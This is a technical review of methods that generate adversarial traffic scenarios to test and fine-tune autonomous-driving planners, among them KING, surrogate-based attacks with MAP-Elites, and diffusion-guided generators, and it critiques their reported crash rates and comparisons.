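A planner that crashes in a quarter of ordinary scenes is easy to attack. In some of the other scenes it may have only narrowly avoided a crash, so that a slight change in traffic was enough to cause one. Other planners do much better on the same dataset. Fu and colleagues' best imitation policy crashed in 4.59% of scenes, with surrounding cars that brake to avoid collisions. With replayed traffic, Charraut and colleagues measured crash rates of 13.14% for imitation learning and 1.74% for their best policy, which they trained by reinforcement learning. The scenes and the behaviour of the other cars differ between these tests, but they probably don't explain such large gaps in crash rate.

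The weak planner makes both success rates hard to generalize, and may also affect the comparison between the methods. ReGentS often lets an adversary change only its acceleration. A planner that fails to keep its distance will hit a car that slows down in front of it, while a more competent planner will brake too.

#### How far the setup differs from the original KING

Yin and colleagues contrast KING's 49% with the roughly 80% it achieved in CARLA and attribute the drop to the difficulty of real-world settings. The weaker planner should have made crashes easier to cause, so something else must explain the drop. It could be the recorded traffic, but many other things also changed.

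| | KING in CARLA | KING on Waymo recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Starting traffic | Rule-based driver on routes near the ego vehicle's | Human drivers, wherever they were |
| Road users besides the ego vehicle | 1, 2 or 4 | Up to about 30 |
| Length of a run | 20 s | At most 9 s |
| Starting controls | Exact | Estimated from noisy recordings |
| Adam step size | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Iterations | About 95 | Up to 500 |

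The shorter runs alone could make a large difference. An extra acceleration of 0.5 m/s² moves a car 100 m further in 20 seconds but only 16 m further in eight. Yin and colleagues also do not report tuning the penalty weights for their scenes, whereas Hanselmann and colleagues tuned them for each number of adversaries.

The two success rates may not measure the same thing. In KING's original test, a crash counted only if every adversary stayed on the road and avoided hitting the other adversaries. Yin and colleagues mention no such condition in their definition of success. If they applied none, the drop would be larger under the original rules.

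Yin and colleagues published their code, but the terms of the Waymo dataset prevent them from releasing the trained planner, so anyone repeating the experiment has to train a new one. Charraut and colleagues, also at Valeo, built ReGentS into V-Max and show one scene of it attacking their best policy, in which the ego vehicle swerves around the adversary and returns to the centre of its lane. They report that the method does not apply to most recorded scenes, because the traffic is waiting at a red light or no other vehicle is close enough. A full test would first require selecting suitable scenes, which they leave to future work.

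## Distilled surrogates: gradients through planners that see images

Many current planners take camera images as input, so a change in the adversary's path affects them only after a renderer has produced new images. When Hanselmann and colleagues attacked TransFuser, they left the planner's reaction out of the gradient. In October 2026, Seyam and colleagues, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, published a method that includes this reaction. They build a surrogate planner, a differentiable stand-in that takes vehicle positions instead of images, and optimize the adversary against it. They render only the finished attacks as video, which they use to fine-tune the real planner.

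The targets are SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two neural planners that use six cameras around the vehicle. SparseDrive scores a set of candidate trajectories, while DiffusionDrive generates its candidates with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a trajectory step by step.

### The cost of rendering inside the search

The renderer is MagicDrive-V2, a diffusion model that generates video from a map and the positions of the vehicles. Seyam and colleagues need 5.4-second clips of 65 frames from six cameras, and each clip takes about 1.4 GPU-hours. *MagicDrive-V2* (2024) reports a similar speed, with 241 frames from six cameras taking 29 minutes on eight GPUs, or 3.9 GPU-hours.

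They estimate about sixty renders per attack, which comes to 84 GPU-hours, or over 4,000 for a set of 50 attacks. They also allow sixty separate optimizations per scene, each with up to 40 gradient steps. A search that rendered the scene at every step would therefore need up to 2,400 renders, or about 3,400 GPU-hours, for one scene. It would also have to backpropagate through the diffusion model each time.

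Other renderers need much less computation. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) rendered about 240 frames from six cameras in 395 seconds on four GPUs, or 0.44 GPU-hours, with a model from the same family. *CriticalScenes* uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a recorded scene as many small translucent blobs. Building the scene model takes about an hour. After that, each new attack takes 35 seconds to render, plus two minutes for a network that repairs the images, so sixty candidates would take less than three hours. Gaussian splatting is also differentiable, since the blobs are fitted to the recorded images by gradient descent. However, it can show a vehicle convincingly only from angles that the recording covers, which restricts the adversary's choice of path. The obstacle that Seyam and colleagues describe is therefore specific to video-generation models, and a tester with a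 reconstructed scene might be able to attack the real planner directly.

### The planning head and the adapter

An image-based planner of this kind has two parts. A perception network turns the images into features, lists of numbers that describe the scene, and a planning head turns the features into a trajectory. The surrogate keeps the planning head, with its weights copied and frozen, and replaces everything before it with a small network called an adapter:

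```
planner:    images → perception network → features c → planning head → trajectory τ
surrogate:  true scene state b → adapter → estimated features → planning head → trajectory τ̂
```

The scene state b contains the position, type and recent motion of every road user, along with the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the navigation command. The adapter has 0.83 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of either planner.

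To train it, Seyam and colleagues ran each planner on nuScenes and recorded its features c and its trajectory τ for every sample. The adapter then learned to minimize

```
1.0 · ‖ adapter(b) − c ‖²  +  0.1 · ‖ τ̂ − τ ‖²
```

The feature loss penalizes every error in the features, even those that hardly affect the plan, while the trajectory loss penalizes errors according to their effect on the planning head's output. Training on the trajectory loss alone could produce features that give the right plan on the training scenes but are very different from the perception network's. The head might then respond to a moving adversary quite differently from the real planner.

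DiffusionDrive needed one more change because its head scores several trajectories and executes the best, which makes the output jump whenever a different trajectory scores highest. Seyam and colleagues softened this choice so that the gradient can pass through it.

They then checked that the copied head reproduces the planner's trajectory from the recorded features. They found that the surrogate's gradients with respect to the adversary's controls are finite and similar in size across scenes, which rules out exploding gradients but does not establish that the gradients are correct. A direct check would shift the adversary slightly, render both versions of the scene, and compare the change in the real planner's trajectory with the change in the surrogate's. At 1.4 GPU-hours per render, a few dozen such checks would have been feasible.

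Building the surrogate requires white-box access to the planning head, as well as the perception network's output for a large set of recordings. This is possible for planners with published weights but not for a closed commercial system.

### Crashes after detection

A surrogate that receives true positions cannot reproduce crashes that happen because the cameras missed a vehicle. Seyam and colleagues therefore examined how often perception was at fault, using *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024), a closed-loop benchmark built from 14 nuScenes recordings. In each scenario, the ego vehicle is on course to collide with another vehicle after about four seconds. The other vehicle may be stationary in the ego vehicle's lane, oncoming (the "frontal" category) or crossing from the side, and it does not react to the ego vehicle. A neural renderer fitted to the recording produces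 new images as the ego vehicle moves.

Seyam and colleagues counted a threat as detected if the planner located it in at least half of the observations between 5 and 35 m. By this measure, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. Raising the threshold from half to 70% lowers the figures to 89.3% and 92.5%. DiffusionDrive crashed in 50% of the side scenarios even though it detected threats most reliably there.

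Earlier results support this. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested two older planners, UniAD and VAD, without the correction step that moves a planned path away from detected objects. UniAD crashed into stationary vehicles in 88% of runs and VAD in 96%. A simple rule that braked for anything detected less than two seconds ahead crashed in only 10% of runs using UniAD's detections and 6% using VAD's.

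But "detected" is a lenient standard. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which UniAD detected a car overtaking on the right, wrongly predicted that it would turn right, and failed to yield. Such a crash counts as a planning failure here, although the error lies in predicting the other car's motion. The surrogate also receives exact positions, while detected positions may be off by a metre or more. The 96% figure makes true positions a reasonable substitute for images, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner would produce the same plan from both.

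### From controls to a predicted crash

As in KING, the optimizer adjusts an adversary's controls, and a bicycle model turns them into a trajectory. This trajectory replaces the adversary's recorded one in the scene state b, and the surrogate plans the ego vehicle's path in the changed scene.

The main cost term pulls the adversary towards the path that the surrogate predicts for the ego vehicle. A timing term makes both vehicles reach the meeting point at the same time. Without it, the adversary could cross the predicted path two seconds late, when an ego vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would already be 20 m past the meeting point. Other terms keep the adversary on the road, away from other vehicles, and within realistic limits on steering, acceleration and jerk.

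KING follows only the direct path of the gradient. Here the gradient also includes the indirect path, which for the cost J, the adversary's states s(t) and the control at step k is

```
Σₜ  ∂J/∂τ̂ · ∂τ̂/∂s(t) · ds(t)/du(k)
```

The factor ∂τ̂/∂s(t), which describes how the predicted ego path would shift if the adversary moved, passes through the planning head and the adapter.

Each optimization takes 40 Adam steps over the full set of controls. The surrogate replans at several moments along the adversary's trajectory, so the attack has to work against a planner that updates its plan. Seyam and colleagues do not say whether the ego vehicle's position at those moments comes from the recording or from the surrogate's earlier plans. The search would be closed loop only if the position came from the earlier plans.

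### MAP-Elites and repeated local optima

Suppose the adversary starts beside the ego vehicle in the next lane. Steering towards the ego vehicle immediately reduces the distance between them, so most gradient searches would end in a sideswipe. Pulling ahead, cutting in and braking might expose a worse weakness, but the adversary first has to move away from the ego vehicle, which raises the loss the search is minimizing.

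RADIUM deals with such local optima by random sampling. Seyam and colleagues use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, designed to return many good solutions of different kinds. The user chooses a few features that describe a solution and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm then works as follows:

```
fill some cells of the grid with random solutions
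repeat:
    pick a stored solution at random and change it
    measure its features to find its cell
    store it if the cell is empty or it beats the solution already there
```

MAP-Elites compares a solution only with others in the same cell. In the example, an ordinary search would discard a cut-in that misses by 2 m in favor of a sideswipe. MAP-Elites keeps the near miss in its own cell, and a later attempt can start from it and close the remaining gap. Mouret and Clune found that this often leads to a better overall solution too, because the search may reach a very good solution through a different kind of solution that looks mediocre. Some cells may stay empty because no solution fits them or the search never finds one.

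Seyam and colleagues use a 5 × 5 grid, with the time gap at contact on one axis and the angle of approach on the other. Each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle. The search in each scene ends after 60 optimizations, or earlier if 15 in a row bring no improvement.

Earlier work also combined MAP-Elites with gradients. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) uses gradients of both the objective and the grid's features, so it can also steer the search across the grid. Seyam and colleagues describe gradients only for the collision cost. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024), a later review, applies the same family of algorithms to finding situations in which robots fail when interacting with people.

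Although the grid has 25 cells, each recorded scene adds only one attack to the training data, because Seyam and colleagues keep just the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle. The grid can still help the search escape a poor local optimum, but the variety in the final 50 scenes depends on which kind of attack comes closest in each recording. Six kinds appeared, including cut-ins, head-on approaches and braking in front of the ego vehicle. Most attacks against DiffusionDrive were cut-ins. The experiments didn't test the search without the grid, so 60 independent runs from random starting points might have done as well.

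### Escapes as training labels

Fine-tuning requires an example of what the ego vehicle should have done. A solver holds the adversary's path fixed and searches for the ego trajectory that stays farthest from the adversary while remaining on the road, avoiding other vehicles and following the route. This step uses no planner. A second 5 × 5 grid covers responses from braking to accelerating and from left to right, and the escape with the most clearance becomes the training label.

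The solver gives the ego vehicle a reaction delay of one second. Seyam and colleagues reject an attack as unavoidable if no trajectory after that delay clears the adversary by 4 m, which ruled out 15% of attacks. This is a better test of whether a scenario is solvable than KING's rule-based expert, which could only brake and did not have to wait before reacting. But 4 m is wider than the 3.5 m between the centres of two cars driving side by side in the middle of adjacent 3.5 m lanes, so some of the rejected attacks probably had a safe escape with less clearance.

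Seyam and colleagues also tested the labels separately by training DiffusionDrive three times on the same scripted scenes, each time with a different kind of label. Its NeuroNCAP crash rate was 37.5% before training. It fell to 34.3% with labels from a learned trajectory model, 33.1% with a label that always brakes, and 30.8% with solved escapes. Solved escapes have only a small advantage over always braking, perhaps because stopping is usually safe when there is only one adversary and no cross traffic.

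### Fine-tuning on 50 scenes

For each planner, the search took about 30 GPU-hours, and rendering the 50 surviving scenes took another 70. Seyam and colleagues mixed these scenes into ordinary nuScenes data, repeating them to make up about 14% of the samples, and trained only layers inside the planning head.

They compared the result with three other ways of producing 50 scenes, using the same renderer and training procedure. Recovery data contains no adversary and trains the planner to return from a disturbed position. Rule-based data places scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles on the ego vehicle's route. Challenger-style data comes from Xu and colleagues' generator. In these scenes, an adversary passes close to the recorded ego path without touching it, and the recorded path is the label. The table gives crash rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

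| Training data | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive, Challenger | DiffusionDrive, Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Recovery | 23.8 | 34.7 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Rule-based | 17.9 | 34.3 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Challenger-style | 19.1 | 38.8 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Attacks on the planner's surrogate | 12.2 | 19.2 | 0.86 | 1.02 |

Training on the targeted scenes cut NeuroNCAP crashes by 56% for SparseDrive and 49% for DiffusionDrive. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.8 points for SparseDrive and 4.6 for DiffusionDrive, so training noise doesn't explain the lead over the other data. Driving on ordinary nuScenes scenes changed little. SparseDrive's average distance from the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 m, and neither planner's collision rate increased.

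Most of the gain came from side-collision scenarios. NeuroNCAP awards 5 points for avoiding a crash and up to 4 for reducing the impact speed, and SparseDrive's score in these scenarios rose from 3.40 to 4.91. In frontal scenarios it scored 4.01, below the 4.13 it achieved with rule-based data and the 4.28 with Challenger-style data.

Training on the rule-based scenes, with solved escapes as labels, brought DiffusionDrive to 30.8%, still 11.6 points above the result with the targeted scenes. Seyam and colleagues attribute this remaining difference to attacking the specific planner, but some of it may come from the targeted scenes' wider range of attacks, since the rule-based scenes contain no crossing vehicles or cut-ins.

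The results on Challenger are mixed. For SparseDrive, the targeted scenes gave about the same crash rate as Challenger-style data. For DiffusionDrive, all three alternatives did better than the targeted scenes. Challenger-style data did best, though it had failed to reduce crashes on NeuroNCAP. Challenger is an open-loop test that treats the recorded path as the correct answer in each scene, and on that path the car passes the adversary without reacting. Seyam and colleagues point out that a planner that has learned to swerve or brake will deviate from the recorded path. This explains a larger distance from that path better than it explains a higher crash rate. DiffusionDrive may be planning a path into a different vehicle while evading the adversary.

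Absolute crash rates on NeuroNCAP are hard to compare between papers. For the unmodified SparseDrive, Seyam and colleagues measured 28.0%, *CriticalScenes* reports 52.7%, and *ColaVLA* (2025), which introduces a planner based on a language model, lists 93.9%. The step that corrects planned paths may explain part of the spread, since Ljungbergh and colleagues found that it lowered VAD's crash rate from 92.5% to 50.7%. Comparisons within one paper avoid this problem but still depend on few situations, because a full evaluation of 2,000 runs repeats only about 20 hand-designed scenarios 100 times each, with small variations.

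### Training on scenes aimed at the other planner

If the attacks exploit weaknesses of a particular planner, each planner should benefit most from its own scenes. Seyam and colleagues tested this by exchanging the two data sets:

| Scenes aimed at | SparseDrive's crash rate | DiffusionDrive's crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 12.2% | 30.8% |
| DiffusionDrive | 15.7% | 19.2% |

DiffusionDrive kept only 6.7 of its 18.3 points of improvement when it trained on SparseDrive's scenes. Its crash rate was 30.8%, the same as with scripted scenes and solved escapes, so attacks optimized against a different planner gave it no advantage over scripted ones. SparseDrive lost much less, keeping 12.3 of its 15.8 points.

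On both planners, every training run with the planner's own scenes scored higher than every run with the other planner's scenes. With three runs of each kind, this would happen by chance one time in 20 for a single planner. But runs of the same kind differ only in the fine-tuning, and Seyam and colleagues report just one set of 50 scenes per planner, so the test does not show how much the result would vary if they repeated the search for scenes.

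The benefit may also come more from the type of attack than from its details. DiffusionDrive's scenes are mostly cut-ins, while SparseDrive's are spread over several types. If DiffusionDrive mainly needed training on cut-ins, a generic set of cut-ins with good escapes might have helped it just as much. The attack would still have helped find the weakness, but the tester could then produce the training data with less effort.

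Scenes that don't target a specific planner can also work well, at least for SparseDrive. *CriticalScenes* used 100 such scenes to reduce SparseDrive's NeuroNCAP crash rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, although the choice of training checkpoint relied on closed-loop performance. The same data lowered UniAD's rate only from 66.7% to 65.2%. Xu and colleagues found that a substantial share of the scenes that made one planner crash also made others crash. This doesn't contradict the exchange test, because two planners can fail in the same scene but need different training to correct the failure.

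### How closely the surrogate matches the planner

Seyam and colleagues compared each surrogate with its planner on 5,119 ordinary nuScenes samples. On average, the surrogate's trajectory was 0.62 m from SparseDrive's and 0.64 m from DiffusionDrive's. They judge these distances, which are 2% and 12% larger than the planners' own distances from the human driver's path, against that baseline. The standard is weak, because a surrogate that ignored the planner and returned the human path would match it exactly.

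Predicted collisions are more informative:

| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which the planner's path hits something | 1.60% | 1.33% |
| Precision: share of the surrogate's predicted collisions that are real | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Recall: share of the planner's collisions that the surrogate predicts | 0.57 | 0.54 |

When the surrogate predicts a collision, the planner is 38 or 51 times as likely to have one as in an average sample, depending on the planner. These figures come from small counts, with about 47 of 78 predicted collisions correct for SparseDrive and 37 of 55 for DiffusionDrive. Some of the agreement may also come from tight situations where almost any planner's path would hit something. Testing SparseDrive's surrogate against DiffusionDrive's collisions would show how much of the agreement is specific to the planner.

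These samples contain no attacks, and an optimizer is likely to find places where the surrogate is wrong, because an adversary can lower the cost through an error in the adapter as easily as through a weakness in the planner. The rendered attacks are a more relevant test. The real SparseDrive collided with the adversary in 32 of its 50 scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 26. The videos follow the ego vehicle along the solved escape, so later frames show it already evading, which may have prevented some collisions. Seyam and colleagues give no matching figures for the scripted or Challenger-style scenes, so it is unclear how many of these crashes the optimization caused.

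A scene in which the planner avoids a crash can still be useful for training, because the escape gives the planner more clearance, but only confirmed failures count for testing. Dividing the 100 GPU-hours of search and rendering by the number of confirmed failures gives about 3 GPU-hours per failure for SparseDrive and 4 for DiffusionDrive, far less than the estimated 84 GPU-hours of rendering for one attack on the real planner.

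The surrogate's low recall means it misses almost half of the planner's collisions on ordinary data, and the search probably misses some kinds of attack too. Seyam and colleagues conclude that a better surrogate would show an even larger benefit from targeting. That is plausible, but a better surrogate might also reveal failures that the two planners share.

### Whether the planner's gradient made the difference

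Seyam and colleagues argue that the exchange test requires gradients that encode each planner's specific failures. However, the surrogate also influences the attack through its forward prediction of the ego vehicle's path, because the cost pulls the adversary towards that path. The surrogate's gradient adds an estimate of how the path would change if the adversary moved. The forward predictions already differ between SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, so they could produce different attacks and a benefit from targeting even if the surrogate's gradient contributed nothing.

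Their experiments do not include a version that stops the gradient at the planner. In KING, a comparison with such a version favoured the direct path at equal computing time, and the failure analysis gives some reason to expect a similar result here. If a planner detects a threat and barely changes its plan, ∂τ̂/∂s(t) is close to zero and the direct path is nearly the whole gradient. But DiffusionDrive detected the threat and avoided the crash in 65% of all NeuroNCAP runs. When the planner reacts in this way, the indirect path could help the optimizer find an approach that the planner does not evade.

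The comparison also lacks a gradient-free search. The estimate of more than 4,000 GPU-hours for such a search assumes that every candidate is rendered for the real planner. A black-box search could avoid this rendering too by scoring candidates on the surrogate. With one acceleration and one steering value per video frame, an attack has about 130 controls. That is slightly fewer than in KING's single-adversary scenes, where random search found the easier crashes as quickly as gradients did.

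Both comparisons would need little compute. To remove the indirect path, a tester would recompute the surrogate's plan at every Adam step but treat it as a constant during backpropagation. Comparing how often each version of the search makes the surrogate crash would take roughly another 30 GPU-hours per planner and no rendering.

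## KING beside generators with learned traffic priors

The kinematic bicycle model keeps an adversary from sliding sideways, but it doesn't capture how people drive. Other generators get this information from a learned traffic prior, a neural network trained on recordings to produce likely paths for the vehicles in a scene. These generators start with ordinary driving and make it more dangerous, while KING changes the controls in whatever direction reduces its objective function.

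### Steering a diffusion model towards a crash

Many of these generators are diffusion models, and a collision cost can influence each step in which they remove noise. In *AnchorDrive* (2026), the network first estimates the finished trajectory from the current noisy one. The gradient of a cost then shifts this estimate slightly, and denoising continues from there. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation*, write out the ordinary denoising update. Adding the shift gives

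```
x̂      = estimate of the finished trajectory, given x(k)
x̂      ← x̂ − η ∇J(x̂)
x(k−1) = A x̂ + C x(k) + σ z
```

Here x(k) is the trajectory with k denoising steps left, J is the collision cost, η sets the size of the shift, and z is fresh random noise. A, C and σ depend only on the step. Without the second line, the model would produce ordinary traffic.

Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, express the goal of guidance as a distribution:

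```
p(x) ∝ q(x) · exp( −β J(x) )
```

The learned prior is q, and β sets the strength of the push. RADIUM samples from a similar distribution, but the tester has to supply the prior.

A simple example shows how the prior limits the effect of guidance. Suppose drivers' braking in some situation follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the cost falls by 1 for each extra m/s² of braking. Guidance then shifts the mean by βs². With β = 2 and s = 1 m/s², the average adversary brakes at 2 m/s². If s is only 0.2 m/s², the same β shifts the mean by 0.08 m/s², and reaching 2 m/s² would require β = 50. Guidance therefore mostly exaggerates behavior that already varies among drivers.

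*CrashDiffuser* (2026) lists SAFE-SIM (Chang and colleagues, 2024) among the methods that apply adversarial guidance to diffusion. According to Pal and colleagues, SAFE-SIM uses a cost function based on time to collision, runs in closed loop and directs the adversary with proposed trajectories, mainly at intersections. It can work without the planner's gradients, since Cui, Liang and colleagues ran it against a recorded ego path, which has none, in *SaFeR* (2026). Neither group says whether SAFE-SIM's gradient passes through a vehicle model.

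The method of Pal and colleagues treats the planner as a black box, and its gradient passes through the diffusion network but not through a vehicle model. The gradient shifts the adversary's positions, and a controller then drives a kinematic bicycle model along the shifted path. If a car cannot follow that path, the adversary's actual motion differs from the motion the gradient improved. KING avoids this mismatch because it optimizes and simulates with the same vehicle model. However, the diffusion model generates a new path for the adversary as the scene develops, so the adversary can respond to the ego vehicle during a run, which KING's fixed controls do not allow.

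A time-to-collision cost can also make the adversary head straight for the ego vehicle's current position, causing an abrupt crash that leaves no time to react. Pal and colleagues therefore aim the adversary at where the ego vehicle is expected to be slightly later. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) applies collision-seeking guidance only within a set distance of the ego vehicle. The guidance cannot bring a distant car closer, so the two vehicles have to come within that distance through ordinary traffic.

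Pal and colleagues tested two planners in 25 hand-picked scenes. An adversary that cut in and braked raised the rate of crashes caused by the ego vehicle from 4% to 23% for one planner and to 26% for the other. These attacks used separate cost functions for changing lanes and braking, so the result is weak evidence about collision gradients.

### KING from starts that already lead to contact

*OnCue* used KING on Waymo recordings as a baseline for its own generator, which inserts a road user that stays hidden behind other vehicles or roadside areas until a chosen moment. Every generator began with the starting position, heading and speed from a successful OnCue scene, from which contact with the ego vehicle was already possible. KING's controls started at zero, so the adversary initially drove straight at constant speed. The ego vehicle followed a fixed path and did not react to the adversary.

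| First crash | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 1,705 | 52.9% |
| Iterations 1–10 | 260 | 8.1% |
| Iterations 11–50 | 191 | 5.9% |
| Iterations 51–150 | 79 | 2.5% |
| Never | 986 | 30.6% |

Optimization produced a crash in 530 (35%) of the 1,516 tests in which driving straight had not already caused one. This is lower than the 49% that Yin and colleagues measured for KING on recorded traffic, but the 35% leaves out the easier tests, where no optimization was needed.

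The result is weak evidence about KING's closed-loop search. An ego vehicle on a fixed path doesn't react to other traffic, so the direct gradient is complete. The failures must have other causes, such as local minima, the eight-second limit or unsuitable starting conditions.

The main comparison in *OnCue* covers a different set of 2,624 requests. The motion distances measure how much the generated speeds, accelerations and turning rates differ from those of recorded cars, so lower values are better.

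| | KING | Other outside generators | OnCue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the requested reaction time | 42.1% | 5.6–38.9% | 92.8% |
| Hits a reacting planner | 12.0% | 8.2–19.4% | 34.1% |
| Speed distance, m/s | 4.03 | 1.55–4.09 | 2.94 |
| Acceleration distance, m/s² | 2.01 | 0.38–2.08 | 0.99 |
| Turning-rate distance, rad/s | 0.352 | 0.269–0.339 | 0.283 |
| Crosses a road edge | 25.2% | 20.4–42.7% | 3.9% |
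| Touches replayed traffic | 48.1% | 38.7–56.6% | 45.7% |

KING's adversary touched the fixed ego path in 69.9% of requests but hit PDM-Closed, a planner that reacts, in only 12.0%. The original KING would have rerun PDM-Closed after every update and adjusted the attack to the planner's new path.

The requests also favour OnCue, because the team chose them from OnCue's successes. In part of the data, across all 6,054 vehicle requests with a usable start, KING's adversaries hit PDM-Closed in 18.1% of cases and OnCue's in 14.8%. OnCue often found no valid trajectory, and these cases count as failures.

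The road-edge figure probably reflects the settings as well as the method. *OnCue* gave KING's off-road penalty a weight of 1, while Hanselmann and colleagues used 20 for a single adversary. With the lower weight, if the map had the original blur, the attraction term could outweigh the penalty, and the optimizer could lower its objective by moving an adversary off the road. OnCue, by contrast, draws 64 candidate trajectories per start and favors those with the fewest violations.

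### Two tests that rank KING differently

In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) also ran KING on Waymo scenes. KING caused a crash in 40.9% of scenes with a replayed ego vehicle and in 19.1% with a planner trained by reinforcement learning. Their generator, SAGE, reached 76.2% and 28.4% at its most aggressive setting.

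SAGE adapts a pretrained traffic model by training it on pairs of trajectories to make the better one in each pair more likely. Any trajectory that satisfies the map constraints ranks above any that does not, and the valid ones are ranked by a trade-off between danger and realism. Nie and colleagues train one model mainly for danger and another mainly for realism, then average their weights to get intermediate behaviour without retraining.

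The *OnCue* team included SAGE in its comparison and used the same penalty for sharp turns and turns at low speed. The two tests rank the methods in opposite order:

| | KING | SAGE, most aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Turning penalty, Nie and colleagues | 5.88 | 1.43 |
| Turning penalty, *OnCue* | 0.37 | 2.39 |
| Road-edge crossings, Nie and colleagues | about 12% | about 2% |
| Road-edge crossings, *OnCue* | 25.2% | 38.5% |

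The first pair of crossing rates comes from dividing the published penalties by 50, the weight that *OnCue* gives for a crossing. The reversal may occur because SAGE learned from ordinary traffic and performs poorly from OnCue's unusual starting positions.

Nie and colleagues' velocity figure for KING also appears to be wrong. They report a velocity distance of 255.5 for KING and less than 10 for every other method with a replayed ego vehicle. If the unit is metres per second, 255.5 is about 920 km/h, yet KING's accelerations were closer to recorded driving than those of any other method.

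### SaFeR's comparison with ReGentS

Cui and colleagues cite KING but do not run it. Their gradient-based baseline is ReGentS, the adaptation of KING to recorded traffic.

SaFeR uses a network that assigns a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. At every decision, it keeps the 20 most likely combinations and chooses the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego vehicle. A second network estimates whether the ego vehicle could still escape, and SaFeR avoids choices that would make a crash inevitable. A bicycle model turns each choice into motion, but the search does not use a gradient. The allowed turning rates reach 1.5 radians per second, which at 10 m/s would mean a sideways acceleration of 15 m/s². SaFeR therefore relies more on the learned prior than on the limits of its motion model to keep the driving physically reasonable.

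Cui and colleagues used 1,000 scenes each from Waymo and nuPlan. They measured the crash rate with a replayed ego vehicle, then counted how many scenes DiffusionPlanner, a reacting planner, handled safely. The last two columns compare the adversary's speeds and accelerations with recorded ones, and lower values are better. None of the measures covers jerk.

| Data and method | Crash rate | Solved by the planner | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
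|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 0.614 |
| Waymo, SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 0.508 |
| Waymo, SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| nuPlan, ReGentS | 61.7% | 53.4% | 0.291 | 0.627 |
| nuPlan, SAFE-SIM | 74.9% | 61.5% | 0.201 | 0.519 |
| nuPlan, SaFeR | 75.7% | 80.1% | 0.179 | 0.510 |

Both generators with learned priors produced more typical speeds and accelerations than ReGentS. The planner's success rate is harder to interpret. If DiffusionPlanner crashes in a scene where the crash was avoidable, the generator has found a weakness in the planner, but its score falls. DiffusionPlanner also drove the ego vehicle in a third of the data used to train SaFeR's escape network, which may favour SaFeR. Cui and colleagues do not say whether the success rate covers only scenes that crashed in the first test. If it covers all scenes, a generator that creates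 little danger automatically gets a high score.

### SAGA: bicycle-model gradients again

Some newer methods don't use a learned prior. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) optimizes controls through a kinematic bicycle model in CARLA to attack AIM-BEV and TransFuser++, an improved version of TransFuser. It adds a fourth term to KING's cost for the difference in speed between the adversary and the ego vehicle. As published, minimizing this term rewards the adversary for matching the ego vehicle's speed, which could make an average-distance cost favour steady following even more.

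Wang, Wu and colleagues describe passing the gradient back through the planner as well. For TransFuser++, whose inputs come from CARLA's non-differentiable graphics engine, they use approximate derivatives, including differences between slightly altered inputs. They do not test how much the planner's gradient contributes.

The test had the same format as KING's, with 80 ego routes and up to four adversaries. With one adversary, SAGA caused crashes on 69 of the 80 routes (86.25%), the same rate Hanselmann and colleagues had published for KING's direct path. With four adversaries, SAGA reached 80.0% at its best setting, one route more than KING's direct path and the same as KING with both paths. The 2% improvement over KING that Wang, Wu and colleagues claim would amount to one or two routes.

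The evidence that SAGA produces more varied crashes than KING is inconsistent. One of the ten crash types, side collisions on curved roads, accounts for 52.1% of the crashes. Entropy, which measures how evenly the crashes are spread over the types, therefore cannot exceed 2.52 bits, but the reported values are 2.84 bits for SAGA and 2.51 for KING. Either the 52.1% and the 2.84 bits are based on different groupings, or one of them is wrong.

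### Feasible, human-like and avoidable

Researchers use the word "realistic" for properties that can vary independently of one another:

| Property | Typical measure | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible: a car could drive the path | Share of paths within acceleration and steering limits | Whether a driver would have any reason to do so |
| Human-like: people drive this way | Distance between generated and recorded speeds or accelerations | The order and context of the actions |
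| Avoidable: the ego vehicle could escape | Another driver's success, or a search over ego manoeuvres | Whether the adversary's behaviour is plausible |

Passing a vehicle-limit check is weak evidence of human-like driving. An optimizer can keep its paths within the limits, and AdvDO's paths satisfied its own limits by construction. Li, Ye and colleagues found that 81.2% of recorded nuPlan scenes passed their feasibility check, compared with 89.0% of the attacks they generated. Recorded driving can fail such a check because measurement noise can make it look physically impossible.

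In SaFeR, too, human-like motion does not guarantee that the planner can avoid a crash. When Cui and colleagues removed the escape network on Waymo scenes, the planner's success rate fell from 86.5% to 52.7%, close to the rate with ReGentS. The acceleration divergence barely changed, from 0.499 to 0.501. The learned prior thus kept the accelerations typical, but the escape network prevented most of the crashes that the planner could not avoid.

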